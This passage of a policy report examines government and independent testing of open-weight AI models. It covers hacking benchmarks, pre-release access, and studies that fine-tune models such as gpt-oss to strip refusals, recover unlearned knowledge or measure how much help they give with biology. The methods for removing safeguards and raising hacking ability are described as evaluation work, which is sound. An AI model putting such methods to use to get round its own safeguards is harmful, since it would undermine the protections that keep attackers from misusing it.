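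UK AISI and CAISI tested two of the same models, so it's possible to see where their estimates part:

| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Gap at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, The Last Ones | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
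| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five subjects | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The two agencies agree closely when they measure roughly the same thing. Both found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. Much of the apparent disagreement between "eight months" and "four to seven" arises because the first figure is an average over five subjects for one model, while the second comes from hacking results that include a newer and stronger model.

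Open-weight models tend to trail closed models by more on long tasks than on short ones. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of the simulated network attack and then stalled. UK AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

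These gaps apply at the time of the open model's release. If no better open model appears for three months while closed models keep improving, a four-month gap grows to seven. UK AISI also warned that its result didn't predict whether open models would match the unusually large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

Estimates from outside government vary for similar reasons. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported that the research group Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and that Mozilla had estimated a gap of three to six months for open models in September 2026. NIST put GLM-5.3 about four months behind leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Epoch compared general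 capabilities, while NIST's estimate concerned cybersecurity.

The direction of the trend is also disputed. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objected that CAISI's chart for V4 Pro showed Chinese models falling further behind, while an index from the private company Artificial Analysis showed a roughly constant gap. UK AISI's figures, published two months later, showed open models catching up at hacking. One strong release can shift any of these trends by several months, so they are not yet a sound basis for government planning.

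For cybercrime, the hacking estimates are more useful, and the lower end is the safer assumption. On that assumption, the time NTIA describes for making policy would be about four months. UK AISI's comparison didn't cover biology.

### What the tests leave out

The Last Ones has no defenders and does not penalise the model for setting off alarms. Its designers also included a route to the goal, which a real network may not have. A 10 per cent success rate would give an attacker a 65 per cent chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts, but on a real network the first failed attempt might alert the security staff.

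UK AISI has since built a harder simulation called Zero Energy. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes it as a company network with security software and no attack route planted by the designers. In December 2026, UK AISI announced that two closed-weight OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved it in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The simulation still had no security team to respond, one important Windows protection was off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended.

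A government can use those results to decide what to look for in the next open-weight models, though they aren't evidence about open-weight models themselves. CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that UK AISI planned to test other companies' models on Zero Energy. UK AISI will need the harder network to measure the gap between open and closed models, because the best closed models can now finish The Last Ones most of the time. Once they finish it every time, further improvement won't affect their scores, and open models will seem to catch up faster than they are.

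A published score can also go out of date when someone trains an existing model further. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai improved it through longer training in more varied task environments. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench. That is more than twice the score the governments had measured for GLM-5.2. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, but the test set-up alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Anyone with GLM-5.2's weights could attempt similar training, though few people have Z.ai's resources.

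The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reported that Moonshot removed hacking data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's internal hacking test, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without the precautions. Nobody had independently verified these scores. A government checking the precautions would have to test both the model as released and how easily someone could restore the missing skill through fine-tuning.

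Better tools can also raise performance without any change to the weights. UK AISI acknowledged that it had probably slightly underestimated the open models because it hadn't tuned its set-up to them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* described a trial in which the company A Security ran seven models in its own four-agent hacking system. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the planted flaws, more than any of the closed models in the trial. This suggests that a ranking based on a government's simple agent may not hold for a criminal group with better software. It isn't good evidence that open models have caught up, because A Security sells AI security services and tested only one kind of task.

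Government tests also provide some useful evidence on price, which affects misuse. UK AISI estimated that a full-length run of the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. Someone could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus. The extra attempts could make up for a lower success rate in tasks where a failed attempt has no consequences, such as looking for flaws in a downloaded program.

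Benchmarks don't measure use or harm. In the CAISI series, download counts come closest to measuring either. In its first month, Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads from Hugging Face as DeepSeek R1 had in its first month, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss. These counts give some idea of a model's popularity but show very little about misuse, because a single download is enough to misuse a model.

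### The politics of publishing results

CAISI published its DeepSeek results in 2025 with a statement from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that American AI "dominates". The results were more mixed, with American models well ahead on software and hacking tasks but only slightly ahead on some knowledge tests. The tables are more reliable than the press statements. Other laboratories can download the same weights and repeat the public benchmarks, but not the private ones.

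The administration also influences what CAISI measures through its instructions. The AI Action Plan asks for evaluations of Chinese models, so CAISI's series compares Chinese models with American ones, which isn't quite the same as comparing open models with closed ones. The American open-weight model gpt-oss appears only as a comparison, although a criminal can download it as easily as a Chinese open-weight model.

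People with different aims use the results. An article in Just Security cited five CAISI reports on Chinese open-weight models while arguing that the United States should act directly against China's AI developers. The estimates also matter to the debate about slowing AI development, because Amodei has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She argues that fear of losing a race drives the debate more than benchmarks do.

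Political pressure may also affect which results CAISI publishes. In a letter to Lutnick in August 2026, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) complained that CAISI had lost one director after four days and another after three months, and that it had stopped publishing results on Chinese censorship and propaganda. CAISI included such results for DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking in 2025, but its assessments of V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain none. Khanna also asked about press reports that officials had blocked CAISI from publishing some assessments. If those reports are right, CAISI may have tested models for which it has published no results.

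## Access to models before their weights are published

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 by downloading its publicly available weights. Test results obtained after publication can help security teams prepare, but they can't stop people from getting the model.

A developer has more options if testers find a worrying result before the weights are published. It can hold the weights back, retrain the model without the dangerous material, offer it only as a hosted service, or let vetted researchers download it under controls. Suppose testers find in March that a model can break into a common office router. If the developer plans to publish the weights in April, the router's manufacturer has some time to write a fix, and the developer can delay publication until customers have installed it. If the weights were already published in February, the manufacturer has to write the fix while attackers have the model.

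The timing of access matters less for a closed model, because its developer still controls it after launch and can reduce a moderate risk to a tolerable level. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

### What each kind of access shows

What testers can learn before publication depends on what the developer lets them use.

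| Access | What testers can find out | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Public service | How the model behaves for ordinary customers | A refusal doesn't show whether the model has the skill |
| Private service with safeguards off | What the model can do without filters | Testers can't change the model |
| Fine-tuning on the developer's service | Whether more training removes refusals or restores a skill | The developer chooses the methods and can see the examples |
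| The weights | What the model can do after any change the testers know how to make | Testers need time, expertise and powerful hardware |
| Developer's documents | How the developer trained, filtered and tested the model | Testers have to check the claims or trust them |

If testers ask a public service for code to attack the router and get a refusal, a filter may have blocked the request, the model's training may have made it refuse, or the model may not know how to write the code. Switching off the filters rules out the first explanation, and testing a version without refusal training rules out the second. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

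Fine-tuning can reveal knowledge that a model has but doesn't normally show. Some developers use unlearning, which is meant to make a model forget dangerous material. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated the best unlearning methods. If a model can again write an attack on a router after fine-tuning on ten cooking examples, it had never lost the knowledge. Testers could run this check through a developer's fine-tuning service if the developer allowed it.

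With the weights, testers can try the changes an attacker might make. They can merge the model with another, edit some of its weights, or store the weights less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware, and then see whether it still refuses harmful requests. They can also compare their files with the ones the developer later publishes, to check that the public is getting the model they tested.

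Testing a model only through its inputs and outputs gives a lower bound on what a determined person could get from it. For example, a model that solves 20 per cent of a set of hacking tasks through its ordinary service might solve 35 per cent after fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues treat fine-tuning experiments as a way to estimate the upper limit. The true limit could still be higher than 35 per cent, because a criminal group might fine-tune the model better than the testers did. Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that the gap in dangerous capability between a model with and without its safeguards grows with model size. Tests on an ordinary service may therefore be least informative about the most capable models.

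Documents mainly help testers choose which experiments to run. If a developer removed hacking manuals from the training data, testers should try putting a manual in the prompt, because filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that someone supplies later. Testers who don't know about the filtering might stop after recording a low score. Documents can also save time by helping testers decide what to retest. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts of a model whenever its training data, training methods, design, tools or form of release change materially, but testers can't limit retesting to those parts unless the developer tells them what has changed.

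### CAISI's agreements with developers

In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had worked with the centre since 2024, renegotiated theirs to match the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. All five companies take part voluntarily. The centre had no permanent basis in law at that point because Congress hadn't passed any of the bills to provide one.

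The agreements allow CAISI to test models before and after public release and to do other research with the companies. Evaluators from across government can take part, and some tests can take place in classified settings. NIST reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. CAISI's published assessments of Chinese models account for only a few of these, so it appears that only government and the companies have seen most of the results.

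NIST's announcement doesn't mention open weights, confidentiality, or who decides whether to publish a result, which are the terms that would matter most for open-weight models. Google, for example, publishes some open-weight models alongside its closed Gemini models, but the announcement doesn't make clear whether CAISI would see both kinds before release. The same uncertainty applies to Microsoft and OpenAI.

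UK AISI has also worked with versions of models that the public can't use, including the unfiltered American models in the joint test of Kimi K3.

Meta, whose Llama models helped to popularise open weights, was missing from CAISI's list. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* on 24 June that the White House was urging the company to join. Meta's absence mattered because it had earlier published its most advanced open-weight models without any public assessment against its own safety framework, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found in *Beyond the Binary*. The framework didn't commit Meta to publishing such an assessment.

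According to 2025 reports, the French developer Mistral committed to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under the code, developers of open-weight models that pose systemic risks should evaluate the models, test them against attackers and report serious incidents. This may produce useful documents, but a developer's own testing does not give a government laboratory access to the model.

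Nvidia has also focused on tests that developers can run themselves. In December 2026, it released Model Risk Bench, a set of tests and training tools that it built with Microsoft and other companies. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026), the tools are public, so a government could use them too.

CAISI has been working with Scale AI on a test whose questions stay private. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses. Governments have good reason to want the weights for this kind of test, because a developer that runs the model on its own servers can record the questions.

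### The executive order and open weights

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order told officials to set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and deciding which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a law firm's summary, developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, which the government would help choose. The order doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or approval.

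The 30 days were a compromise. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. The order's threshold concerns only hacking, so it wouldn't cover a model that was weak at hacking but had alarming biology capabilities. CAISI could still test those capabilities under the separate agreements, if the developer had signed one.

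The White House's AI vetting plan initially left out open-weight models. Officials previewed the plan to large AI companies on 4 August, and *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the exemption the next day. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials had told the companies they might still include open models. By 13 August the White House was preparing to include them, according to *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (PYMNTS, 2026).

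The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds. It would give the government early access to models that developers can withdraw, but not to open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once their weights are published. The capability threshold would already exclude models too weak to need the process, so the exemption is not needed for them, even if they make up most open-weight models.

The final terms are harder to judge because the White House didn't publish the framework after finalising it in August. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that only a select group of companies would know the details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. Outsiders therefore couldn't check whether it covered open weights, and a small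 developer outside the group would have struggled to volunteer without knowing the terms.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot, a Chinese company, isn't among the developers that CAISI has announced agreements with. But it offered Kimi K3 as a service before publishing the weights, so foreign governments had a chance to test it first.

| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 | Moonshot launches Kimi K3 as a service |
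| 23 | UK AISI and CAISI publish their joint assessment |
| 27 | Latest date in Moonshot's plan for publishing the weights |

To publish their results within a week, four days before Moonshot's deadline, the agencies accepted a much narrower test than usual. UK AISI and CAISI wrote that "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" had limited them to selected hacking evaluations. They estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from a single benchmark, ExploitBench, while the other models' estimates drew on more tasks and more kinds of hacking. Kimi K3's estimate therefore had a wider margin of error.

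The agencies didn't say what was wrong with the hosting. They may have been reluctant to send private test questions to servers that Moonshot controlled, or technical limits in the service may have made some tests impractical. They evidently ran more than the simplest kind of test, though, since they reported results from a simulated company network as well as a public benchmark.

They also didn't say whether Moonshot cooperated. Their report treats Kimi K3's safeguards as still in place, which suggests they tested roughly what a customer could use. That doesn't rule out some help from Moonshot, such as a higher request limit.

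CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 shows what CAISI can test when it has a model's weights. Besides hacking, CAISI tested how the model handled sensitive biology questions, and found that its safeguards blocked fewer of them than those of the American comparison models. CAISI also tested jailbreaks and attempts to hijack the model while it worked for a user. GLM-5.2 seemed potentially more robust to these attacks than other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had evaluated. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 includes no comparable tests on biology, jailbreaks or hijacking.

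More time with the same access would have helped only a little. The agencies could have run the network attack more than ten times, which would have narrowed the uncertainty about Kimi K3's success rate. But they would still have needed fine-tuning access or the weights to study what the model could do after criminals modified it. They would also have needed the published files to confirm that the downloadable model matched the one on Moonshot's service.

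The four remaining days were useful mainly for warning defenders. Neither the British nor the American government could order a Chinese company to wait, and Kimi K3's scores were well below those of the best closed models. A developer that launches its service and publishes its weights on the same day leaves even less time.

### Z.ai's delayed release

Z.ai, by contrast, announced on 14 August 2026 that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, as reported in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners got access first. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that Z.ai published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks in the meantime.

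The company also launched a public ledger of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source software projects, according to eWeek. Such a list could give maintainers a head start if they can fix the flaws before attackers use the list.

Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, said he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly giving safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights. Z.ai later described the release in the framework it wrote with Concordia. Vetted partners tested the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then offered wider access through an API and released the weights once the safety evaluations and release preparations were complete. The framework doesn't name the partners or mention any government among them. Z.ai chose the testers and the length of the delay, so the episode is better evidence that a Chinese developer can release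 a model in stages than that outsiders can influence such a release.

Chinese law may not fill the gap either. China's 2023 rules on generative AI services apply to both open and closed models. But Özcan and colleagues found in 2025 that the rules dealt mainly with matters such as content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and put less emphasis on testing for new capabilities. A Chinese regulator could therefore have a lot of information about a model's political answers but very little about its ability to attack a network.

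### Whether voluntary access is enough

A developer that voluntarily gives a government early access to a model this year can refuse next year. Özcan and colleagues warn that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly. If a developer refuses early access to an open-weight model, the government can still test the model once its weights are published. CAISI, for example, needed no agreement with Z.ai to examine GLM-5.2. The developer therefore gains less by refusing than the maker of a closed model would, but the government still loses its chance to act before publication.

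Governments could also offer developers something in return for submitting models to testing before release. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a trade with the large American laboratories, which want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats. To get it, they would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, and each model would first have to pass independent risk evaluations. The offer wouldn't affect developers with no use for the protection, which probably include most Chinese ones.

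Testers who depend on a company's permission may hesitate to embarrass it, and political pressure could have the same effect. Two former officials said staff at CAISI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Critics feared the centre might alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money. Neither side could point to a test result that the arrangement had changed.

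Outside laboratories can check a government's results on an open-weight model by repeating the public tests, but only if the government publishes those results. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the centre had stopped publishing its research. It had also changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Early access to the weights would solve much of the problem with foreign-hosted tests. Developers usually guard weights for fear of theft, but that is a weaker reason to refuse access when they are about to publish them. Moonshot would have lost at most eleven days of secrecy by handing over Kimi K3's weights on launch day, though it might still have had commercial or political reasons to refuse. If a developer does refuse, governments could run public tests on its service and save their private tests until the weights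 are published.

A short window also favours ready-made benchmarks over slower work. Thirty days may be enough for some fine-tuning experiments, but probably not for recruiting volunteers, training them and measuring how much a model helps them in a laboratory. Governments can save some time by preparing their methods on a developer's previous model. Tse and colleagues also suggest using the most intensive tests for open releases that exceed the best closed models and lighter checks for those well behind. A 90-day window might not have tripled the testing CAISI could do, because its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

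Even unlimited access couldn't prove that a model is safe. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian parliamentarians that current tests can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. Testers may miss a dangerous skill because they wrote a poor prompt or fine-tuned the model badly. They can be more confident when they find one. However, Zhang notes that government bodies have recognised withholding weights as one of the strongest safeguards available, yet have no clear mechanism for deciding when a test result should lead to that step.

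## Independent evaluators and controlled experiments

CAISI left GLM-5.2's refusals in place when it tested the model. Much of the published evidence on what modified models can do, and how much a model helps people in a laboratory, comes from developers, non-profits and university researchers. Outside evaluators also check developers' claims about their own models. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for AI companies, writes that these checks can add independence and expertise to a company's own tests.

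### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its staff tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), they wanted to know whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry, or in hacking, and whether its release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Under OpenAI's rules, a model has High capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, towards making a known biological threat.

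In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who couldn't have built a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They trained a version of gpt-oss that almost never refused requests and kept its general scientific ability. They then trained one version further on biology, with a web browser to look things up, and another on 264 hacking puzzles.

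They compared the results with those of three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with those of OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below High. The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and scored lower on the other three. It was generally the strongest of the open models, but on most of the tests at least one of the others scored close to it.

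Evaluators need to examine modified copies, as one of the biology tests shows. On long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released gpt-oss scored about zero because it refused to answer. The modified version beat the experts' score of roughly 20 per cent, though it still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

Further training barely improved gpt-oss at hacking. The model had never refused the hacking tasks, so training had no refusals to remove, and most of its failures were general ones such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. No model, including o3, completed any of the five simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75 per cent of them. Someone searching downloaded code for flaws could make that many attempts, but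 doing so on a live network would probably attract attention. These results are now a poor guide to the hacking ability of open models, since UK AISI and CAISI saw Kimi K3 complete a simulated company network in 2026, although it was a different simulation.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the modified gpt-oss had not reached High, and the company published the weights. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from biotechnology, had worked with OpenAI on four more biology tests. On average, modified gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 on these tests and three to five points better than R1 with a browser. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late to be included, so the set of open models had changed before the study was finished. OpenAI thanked SecureBio, the evaluator METR and the researcher Daniel Kang for their feedback on the work, but this doesn't show that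 they endorsed the release.

Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had. But they also used small training sets and simple tools, and a skilled attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss than they did. Their finding that gpt-oss stayed below High is therefore less secure than their finding that it added little. The below-High finding also relies on OpenAI's own judgement of o3.

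### Whether built-in safeguards last

OpenAI had also tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of gpt-oss by filtering hazardous biological material from the training data and roughly halving its use of several biology datasets. To test whether this had worked, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without the same cut in biology data. Once both models had been trained not to refuse requests, gpt-oss was about as good at biology as o4-mini.

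Casper and colleagues later cited gpt-oss as a case where filtering was ineffective. They also complained that developers often don't report how much data they removed or how much computing power the filtering used, which makes it hard to work out why one attempt fails and another succeeds. Wallace and colleagues concluded that an attacker might not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on the removed material. But they didn't test this, and elsewhere in the paper they list such training as a possible way to make the model more dangerous.

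Filtering has worked better elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute, working with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, found that removing harmful training data could be over ten times more effective against hostile fine-tuning than defences added after training. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used to train the model, but it removed many harmless documents.

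The tenfold improvement is less reassuring than it sounds, because an attacker needs only minutes to undo defences added after training. Casper and colleagues think enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make removing them slow and expensive. They report that filtering seems to hold up best when developers remove material on an entire scientific field. It has worked less well for narrow topics and for habits such as refusing harmful requests. It is unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, since attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

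Researchers have also tested filtering in models that learn from DNA and protein sequences instead of ordinary text. The developers of one such open-weight model, Evo 2, left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans, out of its training data. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes a study that found harmful knowledge could persist despite filtering, and that common techniques could recover it. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering slows or deters attackers but doesn't block them, because they can train the model on public data that the developer left out. Doing so used to take time and experience in computational biology, but AI coding assistants are reducing the skill required.

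### Tests of 2026 models

Tech Against Terrorism, a counter-terrorism organisation, took a simpler approach than OpenAI's. It put harmful requests to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and graded nearly 2,500 answers. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that the models refused outright 57 per cent of the time. In another 15 per cent of cases, they warned that the request was dangerous but answered it. When the stated purpose changed from causing harm to doing research, the share of requests the models answered rose from 17 to 42 per cent.

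Each request was a single message with no follow-up or jailbreak, so a persistent user would probably get more help. Two of the models were copies whose safety training someone had removed, and they complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. Two copies are too few to represent the many in circulation. A model that complies can still give wrong answers, and according to the article, removing refusals can make a model less capable.

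Tech Against Terrorism also compared models' answers about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons with what an automated web search could find. Fifteen models gave at least one answer that went beyond the search results, and nine gave accurate, usable instructions. This comparison comes closer to measuring marginal risk than a refusal rate does. But the graders judged text, and nobody tested whether a person could follow it.

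*Guardrails Under Test* says that nobody outside Moonshot knows how Kimi K3 would behave with its safeguards removed, and that no major laboratory publishing open weights has answered this question for its newest large models. OpenAI answered it a year earlier for gpt-oss, a much smaller model.

*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) appeared two weeks after the date by which Moonshot had planned to release the weights. It compared Moonshot's own service with the official weights running on another company's servers. The comparison has a basic flaw: Moonshot's service had its filter and the model's reasoning mode switched on, while the other version had neither, so either could explain a difference in behaviour. The audit is more useful as an example of how quickly an outsider can examine an open model without the developer's help.

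### The laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment by Active Site, an organisation in Massachusetts, on what people could do with a model's help. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, with safety training but no scientific guidance.

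The tasks resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used harmless materials. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that doesn't cause disease. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group they came from.

Four people in the AI group completed all three tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). One more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal. Hong and colleagues also fitted statistical models that pooled results from all five tasks in the trial, including measuring liquids and measuring RNA. The ratios below compare the AI group's success rate with the internet group's, so a ratio above 1 means AI helped.

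| Estimate | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks, observed results | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Core tasks, pooled model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical task of this kind, pooled model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The first interval is a confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the observed results. If 6.6 per cent of people succeed with the internet alone, the interval covers success rates with AI from about 1.6 to about 17 per cent. AI could therefore have helped or hindered people substantially, so the trial didn't show that it was useless.

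The other two intervals are credible intervals, which contain the true value with 95 per cent probability if the statistical model's assumptions are right. These estimates are above 1 because the AI group did better on most of the individual tasks, and the model uses those results to compensate for how few people finished the core sequence. For example, 68.8 per cent of the AI group grew cells successfully, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. The researchers chose the pooled analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, so its result is better treated as a reason for another trial than as proof of a 1.4-fold effect.

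The trial was too small for such a difficult set of tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By their planning method, detecting an increase from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent with 90 per cent probability would take about 350 people in each group.

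The models also contributed to the difficulty by frequently giving wrong DNA sequences and recommending the wrong chemicals, errors that novices may not have been able to recognise. People who used AI more didn't do better at growing cells, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource.

All the models named in the trial were closed-weight models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 available for the last two weeks. The models ran without their safety filters, which makes them somewhat more like self-hosted open models. Open models have since caught up with that generation. CAISI later found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which suggests that the trial is a rough guide to what novices could have got from an open model in spring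 2026. It is a weaker guide to newer models, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case.

The trial and the gpt-oss study also assumed very different attackers. In the gpt-oss study, Wallace and colleagues assumed a well-funded attacker skilled in machine learning, while in the trial, Hong and colleagues recruited novices and gave them a laboratory. Neither study tested a novice using a model that an expert had modified and shared, which only open weights make possible. Zhang proposes that evaluators describe an attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before they begin.

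Even a precise trial would measure only part of the risk. Suppose 40 untrained people a year attempted a laboratory crime and, without AI, 5 per cent of them, or two people, succeeded. If AI raised the success rate by a factor of 1.4, there would be 2.8 successes a year on average. If it also encouraged another 40 people to try, there would be 5.6. A trial can help to estimate the factor of 1.4, but it can't show how many people would attempt a crime, because its participants are volunteers who are paid to attend. Their success rate also isn't the same as a criminal's. The participants didn't have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or avoid the police, but they had only eight weeks and weren't allowed to study the tasks outside their sessions.

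### Funding and independence

The Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation paid for the novice trial. The first two each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. The industry's involvement matters because AI companies might welcome a finding that their models hardly help novices. However, the funders had no authority over the trial's design, and the researchers registered their main outcome in advance, had an independent statistician assign the groups, and published their analysis code. These precautions make it difficult to alter the main result without being noticed.

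Tech Against Terrorism paid for its own pilot. Charitable money supports other evaluators, but Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls it unpredictable and insufficient. The article proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common fund. Evaluators would then depend less on the company whose model they were testing, but they would still depend on the industry as a whole.

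Governments also buy this work. DESNZ & DSIT Group Commercial's *AI Safety Institute* (2024), a British contract notice, records a contract for biology benchmarks for language models. SecureBio (2026) announced that the European Commission's AI Office had chosen it to develop tests for biological threats, after an earlier contract with CAISI. SecureBio is part of a group led by the non-profit FAR.AI, which will give the AI Office descriptions of possible threats, benchmarks and assessments of advanced models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. A government that pays for an assessment can specify which models to cover and what the evaluator must hand over.

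Without a contract, a government may see only what others choose to share. Scale AI's *First Independent Model Evaluator for the USAISI* describes an arrangement with CAISI's predecessor in which developers could have Scale test their models and then decide whether to share the results with the government. Developers would have an obvious reason to share only the good results.

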